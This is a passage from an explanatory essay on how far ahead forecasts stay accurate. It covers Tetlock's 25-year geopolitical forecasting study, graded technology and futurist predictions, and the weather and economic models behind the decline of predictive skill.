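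Poast finds it encouraging that forecasters classified over 90% of cases correctly, counting any forecast above 50% as a yes. But the events were so rare that always answering no would have been nearly as accurate. It would have been right on about 92% of the proliferation questions, compared with 96% for the experts and 94% for the non-experts, and on about 85% of the border questions, compared with 89% to 90% for the forecasters.

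Border experts were no more accurate than non-experts, so expertise helped on only one of the two topics. The experts' average Brier score across the three horizons was 0.097, slightly worse than the non-experts' 0.092, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Pooling forecasts and stretching them over time

Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years. The 15 experts' forecasts for North Korea averaged 72%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Their individual squared errors averaged about 0.14, but the squared error of the average forecast was only 0.08. The Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average score of the individual forecasts, and the gain grows with the forecasters' disagreement.

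Tetlock and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, the Regularized Bayesian Aggregator. It starts from the base rate and uses how far each forecaster has moved from it to estimate how much separate information each person holds. It did best at 5 and 10 years, while the plain average did slightly better at 25. The researchers suggest that at shorter horizons people know different things, which the aggregator can combine, but at 25 years their disagreement is mostly noise. The comparison somewhat favors the aggregator, because the researchers supplied it with base rates from after the event.

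Forecasters generally raised their probabilities too little when they moved from a short period to a longer one. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over five years compounds to 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for five years gave less than the compounded figure for the longer periods, and the proliferation experts came closest to it. Tetlock and colleagues think the likely cause is anchoring, in which people stay too close to their first number. They acknowledge that the risk might not be constant, but say this did not matter for 1997 to 2022.

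Their own counts for borders don't fit that claim well, since only 23% had changed after 25 years and compounding predicts 41%. (For proliferation, one case in 42 had changed after five years, so compounding predicts 11% at 25 years, close to the actual 12%.) One plausible reason is that some borders are fragile and most are solid. Suppose a forecaster thinks a border has a 20% chance of being fragile and an 80% chance of being solid. A fragile border has a 50% chance of changing in any five-year period, and a solid one never changes. She should then forecast a 10% chance of change within five years, 15% within ten and 19% within 25. She would seem to under-adjust, but her reasoning would be correct, because each year without a change is evidence that the border is solid.

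Compounding is therefore the right rule for someone who knows the hazard, but someone unsure of the hazard should give a lower forecast than compounding produces. The average border forecast was about as accurate at 25 years as at five, and was three points too low at both distances. If everyone had compounded from their five-year figures, their 25-year forecasts for the borders they worried about would have been even higher, and it isn't clear that their scores would have improved.

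### Nuclear war

The table shows the average answers of the 11 proliferation experts and the 23 others to the 1997 question about the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. The last two columns give the constant yearly hazard that would produce each average.

| Period | Experts | Non-experts | Experts' implied yearly hazard | Non-experts' implied yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
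| 25 years | 11% | 18% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The experts gave a lower probability of nuclear war within ten years, and their forecasts have scored better because no nuclear war has happened so far. The two groups' forecasts for 100 years are almost identical. The experts' averages roughly match a constant risk of half a percent a year. The non-experts' averages imply an annual risk that starts nearly three times as high and falls to the same level. Anchoring on a short-term estimate would produce this decline, but so would uncertainty about the annual risk, and the two can't be distinguished from averages alone.

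The coarse scale makes these numbers imprecise. The experts' ten-year forecasts averaged 5% with a standard deviation of 5 points, as would happen if about half of them answered zero and half answered 10%. We can't tell from the table whether those who answered zero meant 4% or no chance at all.

The researchers had hoped to use the experts' track record to narrow down the risk up to 2047 and 2097. If the more accurate forecasters had also given a much lower figure for the century, that would have been a reason to lean toward it. Because the two groups converged, their track record does not help in choosing a number.

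Forecasts varied much more with opinions about deterrence. Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile expected more nuclear war at every horizon, and the correlation rose from 0.55 at 10 years to 0.68 at 25, 0.72 at 50 and 0.77 at 100. Answers to a single question about deterrence therefore accounted for about 30% of the variance in forecasts at 10 years and about 59% at 100. At longer horizons, the forecasts more strongly reflected a general view of the world that no outcome had yet tested.

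The experts' better record also depends on there having been no nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The experts' average Brier score rose from 0.01 to 0.85 and the non-experts' from 0.06 to 0.73, so the non-experts, who were more worried, would have come out ahead. The gap is wider under the logarithmic score, at 3.21 for experts and 2.63 for non-experts. A war between 2007 and 2022 would also have reversed the ranking, but by a smaller margin.

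### Extending the curve to a century

To see how long the skill might last, Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the Brier scores and extended it to 50 and 100 years. The curve, called log-logistic, has the form

error after *t* years = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^−β)

where α is the time at which the error reaches 0.5 and β controls how sharply it rises. The projected error of the proliferation experts stays far below 0.25 even at 100 years. Non-experts also stay below it, though their error rises faster. On borders, both groups reach 0.25 just after 50 years.

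The border result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Whatever the values of α and β, the curve starts at zero and climbs toward 1, so it must eventually cross 0.25. But a real forecaster with no information left can always score 0.25 by saying 50%, and one who knows the base rate can do at least as well. The data can only affect when the curve crosses 0.25, and they cover just three distances. A curve of this type drawn through the rounded border scores at 10 and 25 years crosses 0.25 at about 50 years, while one drawn through the scores at 5 and 25 years crosses it at about 68 years.

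The proliferation projection has a different problem. It implies that the experts would have more skill at 100 years than at 25, and nobody has given a reason why foresight should improve over that period. Drawing the same type of curve through the experts' scores at 5 and 25 years gives an error of about 0.11 at 100 years. If new nuclear powers kept appearing at the rate these lists recorded, about 40% of the candidates would have declared themselves nuclear powers by then, and the base-rate rule would have an error of 0.24. The experts' skill would then be about 56%, compared with 50% at 25 years.

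Tetlock and colleagues consider the curve a weak argument without a theory behind it. They warn that the projections will fail if the rate of change jumps, for example in a wave of border changes. They also suspect that such a jump could especially hurt the accuracy of the top forecasters, because their forecasts were the closest to steady compounding.

### Sceptics and meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues describe two views of long-range political forecasting. Radical sceptics think it is futile because tiny events can change the course of history and nobody can measure those events well enough. They attribute any apparent skill to luck. Moderate meliorists accept that most distant events are hard to foresee, but expect research to find some areas where prediction is possible and training to expand them. The researchers lean toward the meliorists, though they set out the sceptics' case at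 length.

Sceptics object that the researchers biased the test by choosing slow-moving variables in a fairly calm period. The researchers concede this and announced the choice from the outset. They say it would be unwise to draw sweeping conclusions from such evidence.

A related complaint is that the proliferation questions were easy, because anyone who read a serious newspaper could rule out Sweden and Brazil. The figures partly support this. Someone who gave 50% to each of the five countries the generalists rated highest, and zero to the rest, would have scored about 0.054 at 25 years, almost the same as the average expert's 0.05. The meliorists can reply that the experts' pooled forecast, calculated from the country averages, would have scored about 0.03, compared with about 0.055 for the generalists' pooled forecast. Tetlock and colleagues add that the experts kept their lead on the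 hard cases alone. The lead held when the hard cases were the three countries that went nuclear, but scoring only events that happened rewards anyone who gives high numbers. It is better evidence that the lead also held with Iran added, and again with Iraq, Syria and Libya.

Luck may also have affected the results, because Iran came close to building a bomb. When the researchers recoded Iran as a nuclear power from 2008, the experts' lead over non-experts grew slightly. When they imagined a regional arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also went nuclear, everyone's error rose sharply and the lead shrank a little but survived. Tetlock and colleagues are less confident in their later article, where they say the lead would have vanished quickly if proliferation had set off a chain reaction through the Arab world and beyond.

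Luck in the choice of topics can also affect the result. If experts are compared with generalists on enough topics, they will do better on some by chance. In this study they did better on one of two topics. The statistical test overstates the evidence for that win because it treats 126 averages as independent, when they come from 42 questions at three horizons each and six of the averages are for Pakistan alone.

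Meliorists could blame the poor forecasts about borders on the rushed conditions, but the proliferation experts did well under the same conditions. Tetlock and colleagues find it more plausible that the science of building nuclear weapons is better developed than the science of how states break up.

The researchers want sceptics and meliorists to commit to numbers in advance, so that neither side can explain away results it dislikes. For example, sceptics might predict that expertise has an effect size of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and meliorists might predict 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. (The effect size is the average gap between the experts' and non-experts' scores, divided by the spread of that gap.) The proliferation result was 0.4, which is four standard deviations from the sceptics' prediction and a little over one from the meliorists'. The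 border result was 0.08 in favour of the non-experts, which is within one standard deviation of the sceptics' prediction and nearly two from the meliorists'. A better test would have the two camps take turns choosing questions. The later article discusses a follow-up that would run from 2024 to 2049.

For catastrophes, the important disagreement is about rare events. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk and a prominent sceptic, has attacked the use of forecasting tournaments to judge extreme risks. In reply, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) point out in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournament that made superforecasters known asked about events that its designers judged to have between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. They concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect gains from superforecasting methods to shrink toward zero as events become rarer. They write that "neither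 we nor they know" how rare events must be before that happens, because nobody had tested it. They add that Taleb's side needs probabilities too, because society can't take precautions against some imagined disasters and ignore others unless someone judges which ones are too unlikely to matter.

*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) replies that even a good probability can be the wrong quantity to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of a war that kills more than a million people. If such wars kill two million people on average, the expected toll is 20,000, and if they kill 50 million, it is 500,000. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on whether such a war will happen and have no idea which figure is right. The objection has less force when the question is only whether something happens, such as the use of a nuclear weapon by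 2097. But there is still little evidence for scoring forecasts on that question. The study's slow-moving variables changed in 12% and 23% of cases over 25 years, which was enough to score forecasters, while nuclear war did not happen at all.

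## What does the record of long-range technology forecasts add?

The forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored after 25 years were about governments and borders. An estimate of AI catastrophe also depends on forecasting what AI systems will be able to do and when. People have published technology forecasts for decades, and many of the dates they named have passed. But most of them gave no probabilities, and hardly anyone recorded what a less informed person would have predicted at the time.

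### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, searched for old forecasting exercises and studies that had graded them. In his 2019 review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from what he found.

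Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody specified how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might include a chess computer or a program that can only pass IQ tests. A 1972 prediction that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to check.

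Forecasters can get around vague wording by naming judges in advance. Metaculus once asked whether two groups would produce fairly convincing evidence by the end of 2018 that their "low-energy nuclear reaction" devices worked. It named two people to settle the question and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. The question can then be graded, but forecasters have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the physics. Muehlhauser also thinks the method is often too expensive.

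Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers grading this prediction found two sources with counts for some years but not for 2000, so they had to guess from the trend. They also had to decide what counts as a city.

Most of the forecasters didn't say how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Words like "likely" are too vague to help. Muehlhauser repeats an example from *Superforecasting*. In 1961, the US military chiefs told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance" of success, and the man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

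The forecasts also usually lack a baseline for comparison. Without one, an accurate forecast may just have been an easy one, such as predicting that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. A poll of educated people at the time, or a simple extrapolation of the trend, would show which forecasts were hard, but the organisers rarely collected either.

Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since many exercises had no plan for checking their answers. As far as Muehlhauser can tell, nobody connected with the most prominent exercises ever checked the forecasts. He adds that when one method did better than another, the studies were rarely designed to show why, and that the studies' questions may not resemble the ones a grantmaker asks.

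Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's two projects came closest to avoiding these problems. In the older one, experts' forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes on questions one or two years ahead, and 13% on longer-range questions, mostly three to five years ahead. (The percentages are conversions of Tetlock's discrimination scores, 0.027 and 0.021.) This fall was smaller than Muehlhauser had assumed from the popular claim that accuracy drops to chance after five years.

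### Counting hits

The most famous list of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener. They listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts from industry and universities graded each forecast from 1 (most accurate) to 5 (least accurate). About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The pervasive use of computers in business was among the best rated, and human hibernation was among the worst.

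About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright argues that forecasters did better here because computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so they had a trend to follow.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their forecasts. He considered Albright's method reasonable and did not grade the list again. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They described a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Those odds, from 1:5 to 5:1, correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have put the main 100 above 83%. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident,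 although he admits that they described the book as a framework for speculation and that their intentions are hard to pin down.

The forecasts can't be judged by their 45% hit rate alone, because the Brier score also depends on the probability given to each innovation. If Kahn and Wiener had given each one a 90% chance, they would have scored 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If they had given each a 45% chance, they would have scored just under 0.25. All 100 forecasts were also made 33 years ahead, so they can't be used to test whether accuracy falls with distance in time.

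Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much higher hit rate. They extracted 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts, with at least four grading each one, and could give partial credit. The average grade was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also report that 81% of the forecasts earned at least half credit and 89% pointed to a line of research that was still active and making progress.

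These grades were fairly generous, because a technology counted as available if any developed country had a complete system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Forecasts about information technologies again scored higher than the rest. The 38 about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

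Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. They changed statements that a technology was possible if research went well into statements that it would exist, so the study can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident. Some of the forecasts contradict each other. One forecaster said that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, and another predicted one on an aerial gunship. The average therefore combines statements by people who disagreed, and doesn't measure how accurate any one of them was.

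A more serious gap, as Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that nobody counted the technologies that appeared without being forecast. An army that prepares for 81 predicted weapons can still lose to one that nobody predicted. All the forecasts also looked about 20 to 30 years ahead, so the study didn't compare accuracy at different distances.

A small study that they cite did include predictions that things would not happen. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and expected nine to happen and nine not to. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. But if all five mistakes were expected developments that never came, only four of the 18 happened, and someone who predicted that none would happen would have been right 14 times.

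### The study that compared distances

Only one of these retrospective studies, by Fye and colleagues (2013), compared accuracy across horizons. According to Kott and Perconti, the forecasts it examined succeeded about 38–39% of the time at both one to five years and six to ten years, but only 14% of the time at 11 years or more. Fye and colleagues had removed the few forecasts with horizons of more than 20 years as outliers, so the last group covers roughly 11 to 20 years.

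Each of these forecasts named the year in which something would happen, and it counted as a success if the error was no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. A 10-year forecast could be three years early or late, and a 20-year forecast could be six. The success rate fell for longer forecasts even though they were allowed larger errors.

This rule partly explains why 14% is so far below Kott and Perconti's 76%, since predicting when a technology will arrive is harder than predicting that it will exist by a given date. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a robot scout vehicle for 2020, and an army fielded one in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count a hit, because the vehicle existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count a miss, because it arrived 15 years early and their rule allows seven and a half.

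It helps to know what ignorance would score under the same rule. Suppose a technology has a constant hazard *h* of arriving. If a forecaster says it will arrive in *T* years, her chance of success is about

e^(−0.7hT) − e^(−1.3hT)

The best choice of *T* is roughly 1/h, which succeeds about 22% of the time whatever the hazard. By this standard, people forecasting up to ten years ahead knew something about timing. Those looking further ahead may have known nothing, since the 22% benchmark falls to 15% if a third of the proposed technologies never arrive. The benchmark is only a rough guide, because real technologies don't arrive at a constant hazard, especially when companies are already building them. Fye and colleagues had their own model of random forecasting, which Muehlhauser did not find convincing.

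He did like how openly they had documented their work, and he commissioned a follow-up with a target of at least 400 long-range forecasts. The results disappointed him because the researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The true figure was close, at 58.5%, but the researchers marked the forecast wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985. They gave a 1975 forecast about space antennas in 1985 an error of 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972.

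Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the follow-up. It was modelled on the 2013 study, so the same kind of misreading may have affected the earlier grading and produced some of the drop from 38% to 14%. The drop is still the most direct evidence available that technology forecasts get worse with distance, but it covers only forecasts of dates, up to about 20 years ahead.

### Karnofsky, Luu and the futurists

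Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future. To test that objection, he paid the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought about technology but were famous for their fiction, so the sample would not favor people known for accurate predictions.

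Arb collected about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and ignored the fiction. Its graders marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the author's average horizon. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), counts only predictions made at least 30 years ahead, so he does not compare short horizons with long ones. The table gives his counts, and its last column treats every ambiguous case as a miss.

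| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate with ambiguous cases as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the rates that exclude ambiguous cases. He calls Asimov impressive, Heinlein bad and Clarke somewhere in between. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but wrongly predicted that 3-D televisions shaped like transparent cubes would be appearing by then. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

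The programmer Dan Luu came to a much harsher view later that year. Linch's linkpost *Dan Luu* (2022) summarizes him as arguing that futurists have a quite bad record, and that this counts against today's attempts to predict the distant future. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and the best of those whose predictions were clear enough to grade got about 10% right.

Luu grades predictions as written and counts a near miss as a miss. He excludes predictions that are too ambiguous to judge or that nothing could prove wrong. Arb's graders gave full marks to a passage in which Asimov said that computers "may well" be used to foster human creativity, but Luu would have excluded that passage. He would also have excluded Asimov's forecast that the effects of pollution would become more apparent, because it only said that an existing trend would continue.

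These rules explain only part of the disagreement. Even with every ambiguous case counted as a miss, the three writers Arb graded were right 28% to 40% of the time. Removing unfalsifiable hits would lower those figures, but Luu accepts that the three would still beat his futurists. Much of the remaining gap is probably because Arb and Luu graded different kinds of people. Luu's futurists mostly became known for bold visions, while many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would not be too exciting.

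The inventor Ray Kurzweil appears in both accounts. Karnofsky cites two projects in which volunteers graded predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. His predictions for 2009 were true about as often as they were false, but for 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. This rare comparison of one person's forecasts at 10 and 20 years suggests a steep decline in accuracy. However, Kurzweil expects technological progress to keep accelerating, so any error in his assumed rate of progress grows with time. The accuracy of a forecaster with more modest expectations might decline more slowly.

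Luu objects that the volunteers graded whichever predictions they liked, so adding up their votes is a poor way to measure how many predictions were true. He found that only 3 of the 105 predictions about 2019 had an average grade that rounded to "true". A business partner of Kurzweil's had cited a list on Wikipedia to claim that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions were correct. Luu graded the predictions on that list and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%.

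Graders can disagree even when they use nearly the same rules. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model and Arb's graders gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions that could be matched, and the model was generally harsher.

### What a hit rate leaves out

Suppose two forecasters, Dora and Emil, each name 100 innovations, and 45 on each list arrive. Informed people at the time would have given each of Dora's innovations a 45% chance and each of Emil's a 10% chance. Emil has shown a great deal of knowledge that others lacked and Dora has shown none, but we can't tell this from their hits and misses because their hit rates are identical. To measure skill, we also need the forecaster's own probabilities and a rival forecast for comparison.

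Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear benchmark and says readers have to judge the predictions for themselves. Arb's graders rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something "prescient, no trend to go off". But they knew how things had turned out, and a prediction can look more prescient once it has come true.

If the ratings measured difficulty well, the hard predictions should have failed more often. Heinlein's did, with one right and 16 wrong. But Clarke was right on 58% of his hard predictions and 45% of the others, and Asimov on 48% and 42%. Clarke and Asimov each made only a couple of dozen hard predictions that Arb could mark right or wrong, so this pattern may be chance, but hindsight would also produce it.

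Recent tallies have the same problem with baselines. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own one-year predictions, counts 31 of 59 as correct. It says this rate should not be compared with a coin flip, because most of the events it predicted were unlikely.

Karnofsky argues that people should take forecasts about AI seriously if they are right even half the time on hard questions, so his case does not require the three writers to have been skilled in the strict sense. He adds that today's forecasters work harder than Asimov did and state their uncertainty. Luu replies that stating a probability adds little when the estimate rests on a guess about one crucial quantity, such as how much cheaper computing will become.

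Karnofsky's argument is a reasonable case against dismissing a forecast of advanced AI out of hand. It helps much less in choosing between a 1% and a 20% chance of catastrophe, because none of these writers left probabilities to check and most of their predictions were about inventions. Heinlein did predict that humanity would not go extinct, and Karnofsky lists this among Heinlein's better forecasts. But a correct prediction of extinction could never be graded, because nobody would be left to grade it.

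## Why does foresight fade, and why faster for some things than for others?

The forecasts that researchers have scored lost accuracy at very different speeds. Those about borders, for example, lost it much faster than those about nuclear proliferation. Accuracy falls over longer periods because facts about the present go out of date, small errors grow, the rates at which things happen change, and people rarely find out how their distant forecasts turned out.

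### Facts about the present go out of date

Imagine a country where two parties alternate in power, and whichever party governs has a 5% chance of losing office each year. A forecaster knows which party governs today and knows the 5%, but nothing else. Asked whether that party will be in office a year from now, she says 95%. For later dates she has to allow for more changes of government, including changes back, so her forecast drifts toward 50%, each party's long-run share of the time in office. The best forecast is

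probability after *t* years = long-run average + L^t × (present state − long-run average)

The present state is 1 if the party is in office and 0 if it is not. L is 1 minus the yearly chance of losing office and the yearly chance of gaining it, here 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9. She forecasts an 80% chance that the party will be in office in five years and a 54% chance that it will be in 25.

Her skill follows from a standard result, which is the starting point of *Forecast Relative Error Decomposition* (Gouriéroux and Lee, 2024). An outcome's variance (its average squared distance from the mean) equals the variance of the best forecast plus the average variance that the forecast leaves unexplained. The best forecast differs from the long-run average by L^t times as much as the outcome does, so its variance is L^(2t) times the outcome's. The base-rate rule explains none of the outcome's variance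 and the best forecast explains a share of L^(2t), so the best forecast's skill is L^(2t).

| Horizon | Skill if L = 0.9 (5% chance of switching each year) | Skill if L = 0.99 (0.5% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 81% | 98% |
| 5 years | 35% | 90% |
| 25 years | 0.5% | 60% |
| 75 years | practically 0% | 22% |

The two columns differ only in how fast the subject changes, so both could describe equally capable forecasters who make no mistakes. Skill halves about every three years in the first column and every 34 years in the second.

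The same arithmetic works for quantities such as economic growth. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, give an example in which the forecast shrinks toward the average by a constant factor each period. They count a forecast as useless once its error variance is as large as the variance of the thing it predicts. If the present has no influence on the future, L is zero and knowing the present does not improve the forecast. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models*, a 2013 paper on extreme temperatures, notes that without any persistence from day to day, a forecast that uses today's temperature is identical to one that uses only the base rate.

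Thinking harder would not help the forecaster in this model. Gouriéroux and Lee show that the error in a 25-year forecast is the sum of the revisions she would make in each of the next 25 years as news arrived. If she uses her information properly, she can't predict those revisions, because anything predictable would already be in her forecast.

If skill in the scored forecasts fell between 10 and 25 years in the way this model describes, L would be about 0.99 for the proliferation experts and 0.96 for the border forecasters. These values are rough, because the forecasts were about whether something would change by a date, and because the scores are rounded.

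Real subjects also change at several speeds at once. *Utilizing long memory and circulation patterns for stochastic forecasts of temperature extremes* (2025) compared ways of forecasting whether daily temperatures would cross a threshold. A model with a one-day memory had skill up to eight days ahead for daily highs and three days ahead for daily lows. Models in which the influence of past weather fades more gradually had skill up to 20 days ahead for highs and 12 for lows.

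Skill can fall steeply in the first few years and still last for decades if it fades slowly on some of the questions. Suppose half of a set of equally uncertain questions have an L of 0.9 and the other half 0.99. Skill on the whole set is 63% at five years, about 30% at 25 and 11% at 75. Someone who saw only the first five years and assumed that skill would keep falling at the same rate would expect 10% at 25 years and 0.1% at 75.

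### Small errors grow

Unlike the forecaster with the two parties, who knew exactly who was in office, weather forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere. Two nearly identical states drift apart until they are as different as two random days from the same season. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report, which found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days.

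*What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) is a more recent test. It used the main European forecasting model to run ten slightly different 20-day forecasts from each of six dates. In one set of runs the starting differences were as large as today's measurement errors, and in another they were a tenth of that size. The model's forecast from 24 December 2015 missed a cold surge that reached northern Europe 15 days later. One run with the smaller differences also missed it, and put extreme cold over most of the United States instead. After 15 days, each run was almost indistinguishable from a random sample of the weather for that time of year.

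Zhang and colleagues put the present limit of skilful forecasts for the middle latitudes at around 10 days, up from seven days 30 years earlier. They estimate that cutting errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend this limit by up to five days. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) responds to two critics, Žagar and Szunyogh, who questioned the methods and the experiments.

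A tenfold cut in the error is worth 3.3 doublings, so if errors always doubled every five days, it would add about 17 days. A gain of only five days implies that very small errors double every day and a half. In their experiments, Vonich and Hakim found a doubling time of about one day during the first day and 5.8 days later on. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) explains that if errors grow fast enough when they are small, there is a strict limit to prediction however good the measurements. For example, if the first tenfold improvement adds five days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, no number of improvements would add more than ten days in total.

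Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit. Using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, they searched for the starting conditions that would have produced the best forecasts from 732 start times in 2020. These conditions cut the error ten days ahead by 86% on average. In a smaller set of 61 start times, optimised over 32 days, some skill lasted to 33 days. But they found these conditions by working backwards from the weather that followed. They call the result an existence proof and leave open whether anyone can find such conditions in advance. Part of the gain also came from cancelling GraphCast's own faults, since the same starting conditions cut a second model's error by only 21%.

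Forecasters can also predict further ahead by averaging many model runs instead of relying on one, because averaging cancels some of the random error. Vonich and Hakim cite work in which such averages had skill up to about 23 days ahead.

It is much less clear how far this applies to politics. Tetlock blamed the limits of political forecasting on what he called butterfly dynamics. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophy paper about whether we can predict the effects of our choices on the far future, argues more cautiously that long-range prediction may be hopeless if societies are chaotic in the respects that matter, without claiming that they are. A decline in accuracy toward chance doesn't show that politics is chaotic, because the two-party country has the same decline without any chaos.

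### How far ahead economists can see

Researchers have also measured how far ahead economic forecasts are useful. Breitung and Knüppel tested professional economists' average forecasts for the G7 countries and the euro area, mostly from 1995 to 2016, to find the point at which the forecasts became no better than the variable's long-run average. For quarterly growth, the limit was about two quarters ahead. Lahiri (2006) reports a longer limit of about 18 months for forecasts of annual growth.

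Much of the difference comes from how economists define growth. Year-on-year growth is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates, and a forecaster looking one or two quarters ahead already knows some of them. In the Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018), Breitung and Knüppel point out that someone who fills in the average for every unknown quarter will still pass the test on year-on-year growth two quarters ahead. Growth may be slightly easier to predict than inflation when both are measured the same way. Inflation forecasts had the longer limit, three quarters against two, but only the inflation figures were year-on-year.

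The level of the economy is even easier to predict. In most countries, next year's output will be within a few per cent of this year's, so even someone who has no idea whether growth will speed up or slow down can predict it well. Breitung and Knüppel note that for a variable that keeps drifting, the usual measure of skill approaches 100% whatever the forecaster knows. A level can therefore look predictable for decades even when changes in it can't be usefully forecast more than six months ahead.

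These tests do not reveal why the forecasts fail. Growth may return to its average within a few quarters, so there is little left to predict, or new shocks may outweigh what forecasters know. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* observes that meteorologists rarely publish forecasts beyond the limit, whereas economists have no generally accepted limits. Staff at the euro area's central banks, for example, publish projections three years ahead. Breitung and Knüppel suggest reading these more as scenarios than as forecasts.

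### The rates change too

The economic tests, like the two-party model, assume that the long-run average stays constant. If a new technology, a new institution or a war changes the average, a forecaster who sensibly relied on the old one will be wrong. Suppose a kind of event has happened in 10% of cases and the rate rises to 30%. Someone who keeps forecasting 10% will have an expected Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for someone who knows the new rate. Forecasting 50% every time would also give an expected score of 0.25.

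Whether a past rate continues to hold depends partly on how a system responds to disturbances. Tetlock and colleagues distinguish negative feedback, which pushes a system back to where it was, from positive feedback, which pushes it further away. A government that starts building a bomb may face sanctions and threats that make it stop, but its programme may also frighten its neighbours into starting their own. If negative feedback dominates, the rate of proliferation stays fairly steady and old data remain useful, whereas under positive feedback one surprise leads to others. Sceptics about long-range forecasting add that nobody can tell beforehand which will prevail.

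Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster on topics where history came close to turning out differently, though they have not tested this. If they are right, the past rate of events is a less reliable guide for a topic with many near misses than for one with few, even if both had the same number of events.

### Few lessons from distant forecasts

In 30 years, a meteorologist can make and check about 1,100 ten-day forecasts that do not overlap, while someone forecasting 25 years ahead can check only one. Weather forecasters have used these checks to improve. Five-day forecasts of Atlantic hurricanes' paths had a smaller average error in 2016 than two-day forecasts had in 1990. Zhang and colleagues credit better models, better observations and more computing power, but daily checks let forecasters discover which changes to their models help.

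Tetlock and colleagues think experts' knowledge turns into accurate forecasts only if they can learn from feedback. That would help explain why hobbyists on PredictionBook kept expecting too much to happen more than five years ahead, since few had learned the outcomes of many such forecasts.

One substitute is practice on simulations of battlefields or financial markets, which Tetlock and colleagues recommend because a simulation can run thousands of times and its designer knows the true probabilities. People could learn from this practice how risk accumulates, or how a runaway process differs from a stable one. But they would be learning the designer's rules, and for an unprecedented event, people disagree about which rules are right.

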